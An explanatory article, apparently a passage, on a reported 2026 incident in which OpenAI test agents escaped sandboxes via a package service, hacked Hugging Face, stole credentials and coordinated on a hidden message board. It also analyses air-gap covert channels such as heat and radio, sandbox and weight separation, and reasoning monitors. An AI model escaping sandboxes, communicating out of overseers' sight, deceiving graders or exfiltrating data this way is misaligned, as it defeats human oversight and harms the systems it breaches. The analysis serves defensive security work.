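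According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents reached the internet on July 8. By July 11 they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and over the next two days they took credentials and private data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed it on July 21. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

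Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unapproved message board. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only July 7 to 13, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's account of events outside that week.

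Anthropic has had such a problem too. CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* points to a post by the company about three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

### The boundary that failed

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. The sandboxes in this test had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The agents exploited flaws in the service to get out.

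The boundary was therefore software on machines physically connected to the outside world. OpenAI concluded that denying the sandboxes direct access "proved insufficient" when they could reach shared services that had their own outside connections. It had fixed one flaw in early July and resumed the tests on July 7, but the agents found another way out the next day.

An air gap would have blocked every route of this kind, because exploiting a software flaw cannot create a physical network connection. It would also have made testing less convenient, because somebody would have had to bring the software packages in on drives. Drives are also the usual way for malware to cross an air gap.

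The message board could also have worked behind an air gap. The agents built it by leaving notes for one another in the shared package service, which did not require the internet. An air gap does not stop programs inside the network from communicating with each other.

The agents also moved far more data than most of the emission channels could carry. One private file they downloaded was 731 megabytes, which would take about 106 days to send at USBee's highest rate. But much of the hack depended on credentials, which are short. On July 10, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others. USBee could send a 40-character credential in half a second.

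### Noam Brown's remark about heat

In a September 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown mentioned air-gapping the computers as a possible response to the incident and added, "I'm not convinced that would be sufficient." He said that academic studies had shown two air-gapped computers communicating through heat.

He was probably thinking of *BitWhisper* (Guri et al., 2015), which sent data between neighboring office PCs up to 40 centimeters (16 inches) apart, at 1 to 8 bits per hour. One computer runs its processor hard to warm the air around it, and the other detects the change with the built-in sensors that protect it from overheating.

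Heat carries data slowly because air and metal take time to warm up and cool down. With the computers side by side, the receiving computer's temperature rose by one degree Celsius in three minutes and by four degrees in 26 minutes. With the computers 30 to 35 centimeters apart, it rose by one degree at most. On a table in the middle of a room, with no wall to hold the warm air in, the first degree took about 25 minutes.

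At these rates, a 256-bit key would take between 32 hours and 11 days to transmit, and a one-terabyte model would take at least 114 million years. *BeatCoin* (2018), a later paper by Guri on stealing cryptocurrency keys, treats BitWhisper as less relevant because it is so slow.

BitWhisper is better suited to commands. Yisroel Mirsky, one of Guri's co-authors, told Scientific American that "you need only about five bits" for a simple message, such as an order to start destroying data. BitWhisper would take about 38 minutes to send five bits at its highest rate. Unlike USBee, it works in both directions, so a computer with an internet connection could pass an attacker's orders to an isolated one beside it.

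Dellinger (2026) replied in the Gizmodo article *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right* that more immediate threats deserve attention first. BitWhisper is very slow, works only at close range and needs malware on both computers. Meanwhile, OpenAI had not been monitoring the chain of thought of the models involved, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out as it works. Brown himself said in the interview that such monitoring would have stopped the incident immediately.

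The point about malware is weaker than the others. Brown was worried about AI models that already run on both computers, and such models might write the necessary software themselves. They would need to communicate by heat only if the computers shared no network, since models on the same network could leave each other notes, as the agents did in July. A 40-character note would take 40 hours to send at BitWhisper's highest rate, and 70,000 of them would take about 320 years.

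Dellinger is right about the order of priorities. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's claim is more modest than Brown's, because an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. An earlier alert, on June 27, led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided they did not need to stop it.

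Guri and his colleagues tested BitWhisper only on desktop PCs, so its figures don't set upper or lower limits for a data center. Servers in a rack are often only centimeters apart, which would help the signal. But powerful fans or cooling water carry their heat away, and their workloads keep changing, whereas the researchers considered an idle computer the best transmitter.

### Where the weights are during a test

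A sandbox usually holds the code that a model writes, while the weights are on the inference servers, whose AI chips run the model. The model produces text, and other software passes any commands in that text to the sandbox. The model does not need permission to open the file containing its weights, because the inference software loads them.

A program in the sandbox therefore could not send the weights, even with a perfect radio transmitter. It could send only what it can read there, such as the test questions, the model's notes, or a password left behind by mistake. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires this separation between the sandbox and the weights, and also bans interactive coding environments inside Weight Enclaves.

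The July incident showed that agents can escape a sandbox. On July 9, two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and obtained access tokens for a service that stores secrets. OpenAI does not report that they reached any weights. After the incident, the company moved the weights of the affected models to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys.

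A model that broke into a server holding weights would probably find radio emissions useful only if the server had no network connection, because a network would be much faster. Even then, most of the published channels would be better suited to sending a key than the much larger weights. These conclusions rest on known transmission rates and the usual layout of the machines, and the July incident did not test them.

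### What a virtual machine blocks

Many sandboxes are virtual machines. A program inside one reaches the hardware through a layer of software called a hypervisor, which can delay the program's requests or limit how much of the processor they use. But the program's work still affects what the physical computer emits.

RAMBO worked from inside a virtual machine on a PC, and so did three other channels, though with a weaker signal. In *SATAn* (2022), which used the cable to a storage drive as the transmitter, the signal was 5 dB weaker on average. That is about a third of the power, which under the inverse-square law would reduce the range to a little over half. In *COVID-bit* (2022), which used the processor, the signal was 2 to 8 dB weaker, and the hypervisor also caused short interruptions. BitWhisper raised the neighboring computer's temperature by three degrees instead of four.

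These four experiments used virtualization software designed for personal computers. A cloud server may run many virtual machines at once, and their activity could drown out or interrupt a signal from any one of them. Guri did not measure this effect for RAMBO.

A virtual machine protects better when the operator gives it fewer devices. If a sandbox has no access to a USB device or a monitor, code inside it cannot use USBee or TrojPix as published. The operator cannot leave out the processor and memory, because every program needs them.

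Since the incident, OpenAI has required high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. These changes address the kind of escape that happened in July. Judging by the tests on PCs, the virtual machines would make only a modest difference to emissions.

### Who is listening

A model on an isolated network cannot by itself set up a receiver for what it transmits, as a spy can do in advance by renting a room across the street, leaving a receiver in a neighboring rack or infecting an employee's phone. The model would need a human accomplice, or a device within range that already runs the right software and has its own way to pass the data on.

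The message board began on May 12, when an agent left a note asking for a missing file without knowing whether anyone would read it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day. The first note worked because it stayed in storage. A radio signal, by contrast, disappears at once unless a receiver is already recording it, and both sides have to use the same code. With a one-way channel like USBee, the model would also never learn whether its message had arrived.

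Once the agents were on the internet, they could use other people's accounts to store stolen data and tools. Public LoRa gateways are the closest radio equivalent to those accounts, but Sun and colleagues did not test an attack through one.

The lack of a receiver is probably the biggest obstacle for a model acting alone, but this too is an argument, not a test result. The published emission experiments tested whether a prepared receiver could read a signal, so they cannot show whether a model could find or recruit a receiver.

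### Outside attackers, insiders and models

Outside attackers, insiders and models would each find different parts of an emission attack difficult:

| | Outside attacker | Insider | Model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting software onto the machine | Needs a drive, an accomplice or tampered hardware | May be able to install it directly | Already writes and runs code in the sandbox |
| Reaching weights or keys | Has to break in from wherever the software lands | Depends on the person's job | Has to get out of the sandbox first |
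| Placing a receiver | Can prepare one in advance | Can carry one in | Needs an accomplice or a device that is already listening |
| Public evidence | Emission experiments with prepared receivers, and real thefts by USB drive | Rare thefts in which somebody seems to have handled the drive deliberately | An escape through software in July 2026, but no test with emissions |

An insider often has less reason to use radio than an outside attacker or the model itself, because someone who can carry a receiver in may also be able to carry a disk out. Emissions are more attractive to an outside attacker, who can use them without having to retrieve anything from the building. The model is the only one of the three that the company deliberately lets run code on its machines all day.

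An outside attacker could also use the model by hiding instructions in material it will read. The model would supply the software to create an emission channel, and the attacker would pick up the signal with a receiver nearby. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a separate area for screening, but they acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The July incident gives some reason for concern, because OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. Nobody involved in the incident tried to combine this weakness with an emission channel.

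Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned or compromised models, which might try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a "distinct form of insider threat". Version 0.1 of their standard contains no measures specific to misaligned models, although later versions probably will. They argue that defenses against hostile states already address much of this threat.

That argument is partly convincing for emissions. A metal enclosure weakens a signal equally well whether a spy or a model wrote the program that produces it, and a ban on phones removes possible receivers in both cases. Vetting staff does not help in the same way, because the model is already inside and has no background to check.

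Monitoring a model's reasoning could fill part of this gap. OpenAI found that its models wrote openly about trying to deceive the automated graders. If a model planned to signal by heat or radio, its reasoning might reveal the plan before it sent anything. But OpenAI has tested its monitoring on hacking and cheating, not on emissions, and a spy's conventional malware has no written reasoning to monitor.
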